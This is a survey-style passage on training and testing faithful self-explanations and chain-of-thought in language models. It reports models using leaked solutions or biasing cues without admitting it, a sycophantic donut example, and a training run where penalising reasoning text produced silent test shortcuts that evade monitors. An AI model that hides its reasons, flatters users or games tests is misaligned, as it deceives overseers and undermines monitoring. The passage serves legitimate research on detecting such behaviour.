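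This can make a model less likely to admit using a leaked answer. With the divergence in nats, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a prompt contains a leaked answer that the model is not supposed to use, and the model has two equally likely responses that both give this answer. One admits to using the leak and the other does not mention it. If the admission lowers the reward by one point and β is 0.5, the response that omits it becomes exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, and the rate of admission falls from 50 to 12 percent. The calculation is the same whether or not the model used the leak.

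### Explanations that game a preference reward

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in two settings. In the first, the model solved multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" containing the solution to the problem, along with the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In the second, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a person in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, such as toolmaker, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

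An existing reward model scored sample responses to the algebra problems as a check on the incentive. It scored correct answers higher than wrong ones, and it scored correct answers lower when they acknowledged using the solutions than when they didn't.

To measure how much the model relied on the forbidden cue, the researchers replaced the leaked solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Before any further training, the leaked solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but acknowledgements by only 1.6 points, so the model was already using the solutions without mentioning them.

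The researchers then used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses. Accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The reward model may simply have been good at recognising correct answers, so these figures alone do not show that it favoured cheating. The advantage from having the solution in the prompt also shrank, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The pronoun results are stronger evidence, because stereotypical answers rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent and the part of that rate attributable to the occupation grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgements rose too, but only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

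Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model on the reward model's preferences using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

Their remedy gives the reward model some information about how the language model reached its answer. For each response, they also run the language model on the prompt without the cue. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the response before the reward model scores it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the one the cue favoured and the new answer is not. The looser version needs no labels, but it can add a false acknowledgement. If a model gets a problem wrong with the solution in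 view and right without it, the looser version adds the sentence even though the model evidently did not copy the solution.

The table shows the percentage of responses that Ferreira and colleagues counted as unfaithful. They counted a response as unfaithful if it gave the answer the cue favoured without acknowledging the cue, and the model gave a different answer when the cue was absent. The figures use the majority answer from 16 samples and cover two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters.

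| Training | Algebra, 8B | Algebra, 27B | Pronouns, 8B | Pronouns, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Reward from the text alone | 34.0 | 33.9 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Added sentence, looser rule | 33.6 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Added sentence, stricter rule | 31.6 | 32.5 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

Preference training made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four cases. The exception suggests that the effect depends on what a particular reward model scores low. The remedy worked well on pronouns but barely at all on algebra, where every trained version remained worse than the untrained model. This is probably because, according to the reward scores, a correct answer that disclosed use of the solution still scored higher than a wrong answer, so the added sentence often could not change which response scored highest.

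Ferreira and colleagues add the sentence whether or not the response already admits to using the cue. The reward therefore penalises using the cue and removes the advantage of hiding it, but does not favour admitting to it over hiding it. Acknowledgements still typically became more common. To use the method, researchers must know in advance which part of the prompt the model should not use and how to remove it.

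### Rewarding explanations that let a reader predict the model

The check that Ferreira and colleagues use to correct a reward can also serve as the reward itself. In counterfactual simulation training, Hase and Potts run a model on an input x and on an altered input x′, giving the answers y and y′. A second language model, the simulator, reads x, the reasoning e, the answer y and the altered input, and has to predict y′. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

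F = 1 if g(x,e,y,x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

where g is the simulator. Unlike a preference reward, this one depends on what the model did on another input, so it can change even when the text stays the same.

In the main experiments, x contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion or the user's own view, and x′ is the same question without it. Every question has two options, so a change of answer shows that the cue was decisive. To pass, the reasoning must reveal the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer and must not claim influence when it did not. Hase and Potts do not penalise the model for following a cue, so a trained model may still defer to professors.

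If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then raises the probability of the successful text and lowers that of the failed one:

loss = −R log p(e⁺,y⁺|x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(e⁻,y⁻|x))

Here plus and minus mark the successful and failed responses. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a control simulator that saw only the answer.

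One of their examples comes from a forum post whose author ate the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it. The prompt asks whether this was a big deal and says that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned that the act was minor and answered no. It did not answer no when the prompt left out the user's opinion. After training, it still answered no, but in its reasoning it called the act inconsiderate, wrote that it would otherwise answer yes, and continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

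The main measure is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. A simulator that flags every answer as influenced by the cue therefore scores zero. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by at least 31 points on each of four datasets. On sentence-entailment questions, the simulator flagged 12 percent of influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent. The control simulator's score hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning rather than from more predictable answers.

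Prompting Qwen3 235B, a large model from Alibaba, to reason faithfully left it at least 25 points behind the trained version, even when the prompt described the test. A related earlier method rewrites only the reasoning in which a monitor missed the cue. In one comparison, it improved the score by 5 points, while counterfactual simulation training improved it by 27.

Rewriting also did better than reinforcement learning that only sampled responses and rewarded the good ones. Rewriting reached a score of 78 percent after two hours of training, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On cues absent from training, rewriting scored 81 percent and reinforcement learning about 67 percent. This may be because a model that almost never mentions a cue produces very few good examples for reinforcement learning to reward. Reinforcement learning also lengthened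 the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it about the same, at 133.

The gains were much smaller for cues that count against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Training on such cues raised Qwen3 235B's score only from 53 to 57 percent, whereas the score for cues that favour an option rose from 34 to 72 percent. Hase and Potts relate this to the trouble language models have had with negation.

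They also tried more general alterations, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. They kept only altered questions to which the model and the simulator gave different answers, so that the simulator needed the reasoning to predict the model's answer. Predictions improved by about two points. On two of the four datasets, the control simulator also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without the explanation becoming more informative. Predictions did not improve on a fifth dataset, MMLU, and skills learned on cues did not carry over to general alterations, or vice versa.

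### Mentioning a factor exactly when it changes the decision

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or phrase into the input and check whether the model's decision changes. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model infers that Jordan wanted to help. With the word "secretly" inserted, the model might infer instead that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The explanation should mention "secretly" if the decision changes and leave it out otherwise.

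Let I be one if the insertion changes the decision, and let M be one if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

In each training set, half the insertions change the decision, so a model gains nothing by always mentioning the insertion or by never mentioning it, since either policy is right half the time.

The model first makes its decision. It then receives a separate prompt containing the altered input and that decision, and writes an explanation. Only the explanation contributes to the training loss. The method therefore produces post-hoc explanations by design. It differs from imitating human explanations in what it rewards.

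The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with insertions that were either random words or biasing phrases, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They evaluated the models by the correlation between mention (M) and influence (I), which is zero for a model that mentions insertions at random. With random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With biasing phrases, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree about 83 percent of the time.

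For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to detect influence but did not disclose it in their explanations, which were often generic, such as that the word did not affect the decision. Detecting an influence and mentioning it are evidently separate skills for these models, so the reward has to target mentioning it.

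For biasing phrases, the paper gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for the explanations and for the yes-or-no answers. Two different tasks are unlikely to give identical scores for both models, so one pair may be a copying error. The random-word results do not have this problem.

The labels may also have become outdated during training. Cheah and colleagues computed I once, from the original model, and did not update it as training changed the model. An insertion that changed the original model's decision may not change the trained model's decision, and the reward would then favour a false report. They acknowledge this problem but did not measure how much the decisions changed. The paper also contains conflicting descriptions of whether the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If it used the original model's, the scores would show how well the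 trained model describes those decisions rather than its own.

The researchers looked for two ways of gaming the reward. The models did not copy long stretches of the prompt to guarantee a match. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but also gives the reader less information. Another gap in the reward is that the software detects mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that named "secretly" only to deny its influence would presumably count as a mention.

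Models trained on one set of tasks scored well on others, with correlations of up to 0.691. Transfer between types of insertion was weak. Llama trained on random words reached 0.178 on biasing phrases, but Qwen showed no such transfer. Training on biasing phrases did not transfer to random words in either model.

### How much untrained explanations already predict

The value of this training depends on how informative explanations are without it. Mayne and colleagues, who found that ordinary self-explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap to perfect prediction, used altered inputs from real datasets. They gave a model the description of a patient or an employee, for example, and then a similar case from the same data that differed in at most two features. If A₀ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the measure is

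gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 87 percent has a gain of 35 percent, since it removes 7 of the 20 points of error. The average gain was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6 percent, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43 percent. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3 32B, the gain was 36 percent, while a reader who knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached 78 percent.

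The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. If explanations help because they draw on the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, the substitutes should help less.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation (%) | Gain from another model's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
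| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the readers was information that a competent outsider could supply from the question and the answer, such as which symptoms usually suggest heart disease.

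Access to a model's internal states does not necessarily help with such predictions either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript.

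Good average results can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning and asked the models to explain the resulting changes in their answers. For extreme hints, more than 90 percent of the explanations did not disclose the influence, and the models instead gave unrelated reasons that made them appear well aligned. This finding is compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues, because they studied questions where a model has little to gain from misreporting its reasons.

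### How an explanation written afterwards can pass

All of these tests compare the explanation with the model's decisions, and none requires the explanation to have influenced them. The arrangement from Cheah and colleagues makes this plain:

p(y|x) p(e|x,y)

The model has already made its decision when it writes the explanation e, so e is not necessary for that decision. The explanation can still earn the full reward if it correctly identifies what changed the decision.

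A generator could also learn when to mention the teacher from patterns an outsider could see, without any access to how it made the particular decision. For example, it might learn during training that a teacher's opinion usually changes its answers to difficult questions but rarely its answers to easy ones, and mention the teacher accordingly. Training a different network on the same labels would show how much of the score comes from such patterns.

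In counterfactual simulation training, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning may well influence the answer. But the reward does not measure whether it does. The trained model might have settled on "no" when it read the user's opinion about the donut, and then written the sentence about adjusting its response, or that sentence might now cause the answer. The simulator would make the same prediction in either case.

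For many purposes this does not matter. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision needs a correct answer, and it matters little whether the computer produced it before or after the decision. A post-hoc explanation that passes these tests is also much better than one that merely resembles human explanations. The fourth reviewer of Zhou and colleagues objected that the displayed reason led the reader to expect the wrong label for a similar review, and a reward for correct prediction penalises that fault.

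Whether the decision depends on the explanation e matters more when someone wants to use e on inputs unlike those in training. If the decision does not depend on e, a false explanation does not change the decision, and only the reward for accurate reporting keeps the explanation correct. That reward covers the alterations researchers thought to include. The weak results on cues against an option and the poor transfer between types of insertion suggest that the protection does not extend far beyond those alterations.

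It also matters to anyone who hopes to stop a model by reading its reasoning. If the model can carry out a harmful plan only by writing it out, a monitor has a chance to notice it. A model that can act without the text may have been trained to report its reasons accurately, but it can stop doing so and still be able to act. Methods that change the update instead of the reward, such as reasoning-only gradients, address the model's dependence on the text but not the accuracy of its reports.

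A reward for agreement between explanation and behaviour has another ambiguity, because the model can increase agreement by changing either one. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training that fits a model's self-descriptions to its behaviour from training that fits its behaviour to its self-descriptions. When GPT-5.2 claimed to follow a principle of inaction but swerved once the sexes were swapped, training could have taught it to report that sex affected its decision or to stop swerving. Many people would prefer that it stop swerving, but that would change the model's behaviour without improving its explanation of the original decision.

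Pres and colleagues also warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model that becomes too cautious ever to contradict itself. A model that answered yes to everything would be perfectly predictable without any explanation. This is why Hase and Potts's control simulator is important. On the two datasets where both the control and main simulators improved, the reward had made the behaviour easier to predict without making the reasoning more revealing.

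### Penalising an admission

Training can also lower the reward because of what an explanation says. This is tempting when a model's reasoning openly describes misconduct, such as a plan to pass a test with a shortcut instead of solving the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

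The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent reflects growth in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. The 61 percent fall is much larger because it counts words, not shortcuts. Someone tracking only the wording would have seen a great improvement while the behaviour got worse.

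In a comparable run where the grader was no longer shown the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google treats this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although the evidence comes from comparing only two runs.

Whether a penalty on the reasoning text backfires depends on how it interacts with the reward for the task. Suppose an honest attempt passes the test 60 percent of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a pass earns one point. A penalty of half a point applies whenever the reasoning discusses a shortcut. The average rewards are then:

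| Response | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut worse than an honest attempt, as intended, but the silent shortcut now earns the highest reward. Raising the penalty would not help, because it applies only when the explanation describes the shortcut. The model can still take the shortcut for the task reward and avoid the penalty by leaving it out of the explanation.

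The result would be different if the model needed the text to carry out the shortcut. If it succeeded only 30 percent of the time without the text, the silent shortcut would earn 0.3 points on average, and honest attempts would earn the most. The penalty would then reduce use of the shortcut itself, but only until the model could carry it out silently more than 60 percent of the time. After that, the silent shortcut would again earn more than honest attempts.

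A penalty can also be unrelated to the task reward. For example, if a penalty discourages switching between languages and the model reasons equally well in one language, the model can avoid the penalty without losing any reward for its answers, so it is under no particular pressure to hide anything.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even without explicit penalties. For example, the grader may accidentally be shown the reasoning. Even if the grader sees only the final output, training on that output can change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. A reward model that gives lower scores to answers containing admissions could therefore make admissions rarer in the reasoning too.

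A counterfactual reward discourages a model from leaving things out of its explanation, while a penalty on wording encourages it to. Cheah and colleagues' rule gives an explanation one point if it mentions a decisive factor and zero if it omits that factor. Applying the rule to the shortcuts in Google's run would have required knowing which feature of each task made the shortcut possible and rerunning the model without that feature.

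## Does the argument from reliance to faithfulness go through?

Researchers who train a model to rely on its explanation usually hope that the explanation will then be faithful. The argument behind this hope has four premises:

1. No bypass: the prediction y depends on the input x only through the explanation e.
2. Shared meaning: the predictor uses e according to the meaning a reader gives it.
3. Stated reasons: the considerations that e states are the ones that led the generator to produce it.
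4. New inputs: all of this also holds for inputs outside the training data.

Therefore, e is faithful.

The argument needs fewer premises under some definitions of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues, who developed CASE, call a process faithful if p(y|x,e) = p(y|e), which is just the no-bypass premise. By that definition, a strict bottleneck makes every explanation faithful, even the single pixel whose position stood for a digit. The other premises matter if a faithful explanation has to reflect what determined the prediction.

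### What an architecture or a loss can secure

| Premise | Architecture | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | Guarantees it, if the predictor receives only e | Makes a bypass smaller or rarer |
| Shared meaning | Guarantees it only if fixed rules determine how the predictor reads e | Discourages private codes |
| Stated reasons | Cannot guarantee it | Can check some of its consequences |
| New inputs | Extends its own guarantees to every input | Gives no guarantee by itself |

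Shared meaning is hard to ensure because the predictor is usually a network that has learned to read e. In an exception that Viteri and colleagues mention, Lyu and colleagues (2023) have a model rewrite the question in code or another formal language, which a computer then executes. The language's rules fix what the code means, and training cannot change them. A concept bottleneck comes close if its predictor learned from human labels and receives only rounded values. Encoding is still possible with highlighted words or ordinary prose, and unrounded concept values can leak extra information.

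Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, tested whether highlights contain such signals. They trained a separate classifier to recover a model's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone, without the words. On film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1 percent of the time with highlights from the method of Lei and colleagues and 54.2 percent with those from FRESH, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The patterns contained some information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used it.

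The stated reasons are the hardest part of the explanation to make faithful. A loss computed from the outputs cannot distinguish a network that reaches its answer by weighing the considerations it writes down from one that picks its answer first and then writes the same text. Such a loss can still be used to check what the stated reasons imply, as Hase and Potts do when they test whether a model's reasoning predicts its answer to an altered question.

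### When the explanation is only the answer

Suppose e is just the word "positive". A predictor that receives only this word has no bypass, and it outputs "positive", as any reader would expect. The word is sufficient, complete and necessary, and it contains no considerations that could be false. But it doesn't explain why the model classified the review as positive.

The argument therefore also requires e to give reasons for the result. The usual objectives do little to enforce this. A length penalty even favours an explanation that only states the answer, since hardly anything shorter could determine the label. Executing the explanation as code does not help, because the generator could write a one-line program that prints "positive".

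Banning the label from e still allows close substitutes such as "The reviewer is delighted". Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with a long review of a book holder, which the reviewer calls nice, strong and sturdy but a little too expensive. They imagine two models that both predict "positive". One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough to summarise the review. The first model's generator must already have weighed the praise against the complaints, and its predictor simply follows that choice. The highlight doesn't show a user whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision.

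An explanation that copies the whole review would also satisfy the no-bypass premise, but the predictor would then do all the classifying, and the explanation would not show the predictor's reasons. If the explanation is just the word "positive", the generator does all the classifying instead. A useful explanation has to fall somewhere between these extremes, and the no-bypass premise does not determine where.

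### When the generator decides first

Suppose a generator has learned that short reviews are usually favourable. It receives a short review, chooses "positive", and then writes "The food is wonderful" to support that label. The predictor sees only this sentence, so there is no bypass, and it interprets the sentence in the ordinary way, so the meaning is shared. It outputs "positive". Replacing the sentence with "The food is awful" would change the label, so the explanation is also necessary, even though the generator chose the label because of the review's length.

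We can detect this by editing the review x, but not by editing the explanation e. If we delete the praise for the food, the generated explanation cites the service instead and the label stays the same. If we add a few paragraphs of neutral description, the label may change even though the praise for the food is intact. Testing the stated reasons therefore requires changing the considerations in x, because changing e tests only reliance.

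Jacovi and Goldberg call this pattern "predict-select-predict". The model is designed to select and then predict, but the generator makes a hidden prediction before it selects. The explanation shows what the predictor used but not why the generator chose it, as with the word "disappointed" in their invented film review.

### Written steps as working memory

Viteri and colleagues have a reply to this objection that applies to hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do in sequence for each token. It processes the question once as it reads, and each token it writes gives it another pass through the network, which can use the results already written. If the problem needs more successive steps than the network can complete while reading, the model cannot settle the answer before it starts to write, so it has no answer to justify at that point.

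For a long calculation, this is a good argument. A model that cannot add fifteen numbers in one step has to find the partial sums, and if it writes them down and uses them, they are the considerations that produced the answer. The argument is weaker evidence that the words themselves are faithful, because the hidden states behind the text can carry results that the text does not mention. Its strength depends on the model as well as the problem, since a more capable model may not need steps that a smaller one did.

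The reply is weak for easy problems. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict models' answers before the models had written any reasoning. They tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal vector at the last token before the reasoning, then subtracted the average vector for runs that ended in "no" from the average for runs that ended in "yes". They predicted the answer to each new question from how closely its vector aligned with this difference.

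The table averages their results over the five models. Predictability is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Predictability of the answer beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Is a social action acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 |
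| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are less predictable in advance on tasks where reasoning helps more. The tasks at the extremes fit this, but reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions as on logical deduction, and the sports answers were much easier to predict. A gain of nine points can come from reasoning that changes about one answer in ten, while the model settles the others beforehand. On the logic questions, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were the most predictable. An improvement in average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a particular answer was still undecided when the model began to write.

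An answer can also be predictable before the model has settled on it, just as someone who calculates quickly can predict the result of a sum that another person is still working out. Cox and colleagues therefore added the difference vector to the model's internal state while it wrote, pushing it towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. In one example, a model that had correctly answered a question about sport changed its answer and wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The false statement supports the new answer, so the reasoning is coherent, but the added vector caused both the statement and the answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

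This evidence has limits. The researchers kept adding the vector until the model had answered, so some of the effect may have reached the answer without passing through the text. And when they repeated the experiment on a model trained to reason, neither kind of vector changed many answers.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can mislead even when it correctly describes the model's design. They draw on psychological research showing that people explain behaviour by attributing intentions, and argue that people do the same with models. A reader who sees a highlighted passage is likely to understand it in one of two ways.

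The selected passage can be read as a summary or as evidence. If it is a summary, the model picked out the important parts of the text before making its decision and based the decision on them, so the passage contains all the information that influenced the decision. If it is evidence, the model made its decision from the full text and then picked out a passage that supports it.

The design of a model that selects words and then predicts from them does not guarantee that the words are a summary, though they appear to be one. If the generator, which selects the words, is trained on the task, training can reward it for making a decision before selecting them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a guarantee would require a generator with no access to the task, and they knew of no such model. The design also does not guarantee that the words are evidence for a decision made from the full text, because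 the final prediction comes after the selection.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal, the model predicts first and then checks that a highlight leads it to the same label. This justifies reading the highlight as evidence, but it doesn't determine which evidence to show, since many passages in a long review may pass the check. They suggest passages that show why the model chose one label over a particular alternative, because people usually want explanations of that kind.

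Viteri and colleagues have a similarly modest aim, which is to produce a text that suffices for the answer. The model derives its answer from this text, whereas a highlight is selected after the decision. But both approaches are meant to provide support for the answer, not an account of how the model reached it.

Whether this is enough depends on what the reader wants to do. A correct chain of additions establishes the total however the model arrived at it, and a reader can check each step. A sound argument for rejecting a job applicant is less reassuring, because there may be equally sound arguments for accepting the same person. In that case the reader wants to know what made the model choose one side, and an argument can suffice for the answer without showing that.

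### A low average loss allows rare bypasses

A loss is an average over training data, so a low value can hide a few large failures. Suppose a designer measures the bypass by the divergence D(p(y|x,e)‖p(y|e)). On 99 percent of inputs the divergence is zero. On the remaining 1 percent, the explanation points to one label with a probability of 0.99, but seeing x reverses the probabilities. The divergence for those inputs is

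0.99 log₂(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits

and the average over all inputs is only 0.065 bits. The average would be about the same if x shifted every prediction from 50 to 65 percent. In that case, the explanation is slightly incomplete for every input. In the 1 percent case, it is perfect for most users and completely wrong about the prediction for a few, and the loss cannot distinguish the two.

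A low average does limit how many inputs can have a large bypass. Divergence is never negative, so if its average is L, at most a share L/d of the inputs can have a divergence of d bits or more. With an average of 0.065 bits, at most 6.5 percent of inputs can have a bypass of one bit or more. But this bound holds only for the mix of inputs used to compute the average. If the affected inputs make up 20 percent of the cases in use instead of 1 percent, the average bypass rises to 1.3 bits even though the model hasn't changed.

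Testing on random examples has the same weakness. A test of 500 questions would contain about five from the affected 1 percent, and finding no bypass in 99 percent of cases would look excellent. If the bypass affects only one input in 10,000, the test has a 95 percent chance of containing no affected inputs. Such inputs may still matter a great deal if they share a feature, such as a phrase that someone can insert deliberately.

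A strict bottleneck has no rare exceptions of this kind, because the predictor never receives x. But it does not guarantee the other premises, so users have to rely on tests for those. A predictor that interprets ordinary sentences correctly in training may respond strangely to an unusual one, and a generator whose explanations usually reflect its real reasons may produce one that doesn't when given an unfamiliar question.

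### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Different tests can rank the same explanations in different orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine this problem for explanations that score or select input features. They construct a model that gives a score of 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing the first, second, third or fourth feature on its own lowers that score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points. Three explanations score the features differently, and the table labels each by its two highest-ranked features.

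| Top two features | Error in predicting the effect of each feature (lower is better) | Points lost when only these two remain (lower is better) | Points lost when these two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test gives a different explanation the highest score, and none of these results is a measurement error. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect because each can largely make up for the loss of the other, but removing both lowers the score by 19 of the 20 points. Which features matter most depends on whether we mean their separate effects, their joint effects, or what they can support by themselves.

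Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is generally why the tests disagree. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of highlighted words does not specify which claim it makes. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Whoever designs a test has to choose which claim to check, which altered inputs to compare, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues hold that these choices must be justified by the explanation's intended use.

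Their example is the notice American lenders must send to people they turn down, giving the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the contributing factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

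Ranking the factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice but fail in other cases. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests share one understanding of faithfulness and differ only in how they make it precise. Their choice of tests partly explains this conclusion. Their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's score on an input with its scores on altered versions of that input. They acknowledge a rival understanding, under which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. None of the eight tests they analyse would distinguish a generator that uses its stated reasons to reach its answer from one that reaches the answer first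 and produces the same output.

### Whether tests can recognise a planted reason

Another way to judge a test is to apply it where the right answer is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. They told the first version that Rihanna is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first version, so a good test should give it a higher score for that version.

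The table shows how often, in percent, each of five tests for chains of thought favoured the faithful explanation. Ties count as half, so a test that assigned scores at random would get 50. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B first, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with filler | 82.8 / 89.3 | 63.0 / 84.3 | 68.2 / 58.5 |
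| Cut the reasoning short | 75.6 / 83.8 | 56.6 / 72.4 | 46.8 / 43.5 |
| Insert a mistake | 53.4 / 42.7 | 61.4 / 57.9 | 54.2 / 40.2 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 55.6 / 52.5 | 42.5 / 38.5 | 44.8 / 52.5 |
| Compare which input words mattered | 55.9 / 59.8 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 44.2 / 48.8 |

The filler test did best overall and was the only one of the five to beat chance on multi-step questions. A fourth task used analogies, but the models often did not seem to accept the planted facts, so Zaman and Srivastava consider those results unreliable.

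The success of the filler test is less impressive than it looks. The score of an explanation is the model's score for the answer y with the explanation in place, minus its score with the filler:

F(e) = s(y|x,e) − s(y|x,filler)

If the same filler replaces two explanations, e₁ and e₂, the last term cancels when we compare them:

F(e₁) − F(e₂) = s(y|x,e₁) − s(y|x,e₂)

The test then ranks explanations by how probable they make the answer. The terms cancel only approximately in the original version, because it uses more filler for longer explanations. They cancel exactly in a variant that uses the same short string every time, and that variant generally did better.

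In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava also planted each fact by stating it in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations themselves. A test could therefore succeed by detecting that an explanation agrees with the prompt. The results show that some tests can identify the right reason in a supplied explanation. Because no generator produced these explanations, the results cannot show whether a test would detect a generator that decides before it explains.

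They also don't establish that the filler test is good for comparing models. Wang and colleagues chose it as one of their main tests because of this study, but they count how often the answer changes, while the version that succeeded in the study measures how much the score changes. With Qwen, the version that records only whether the answer changes scored 50.0 percent on fact-checking, which is chance. It scored this low partly because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so the study offers little evidence either way about such counts.

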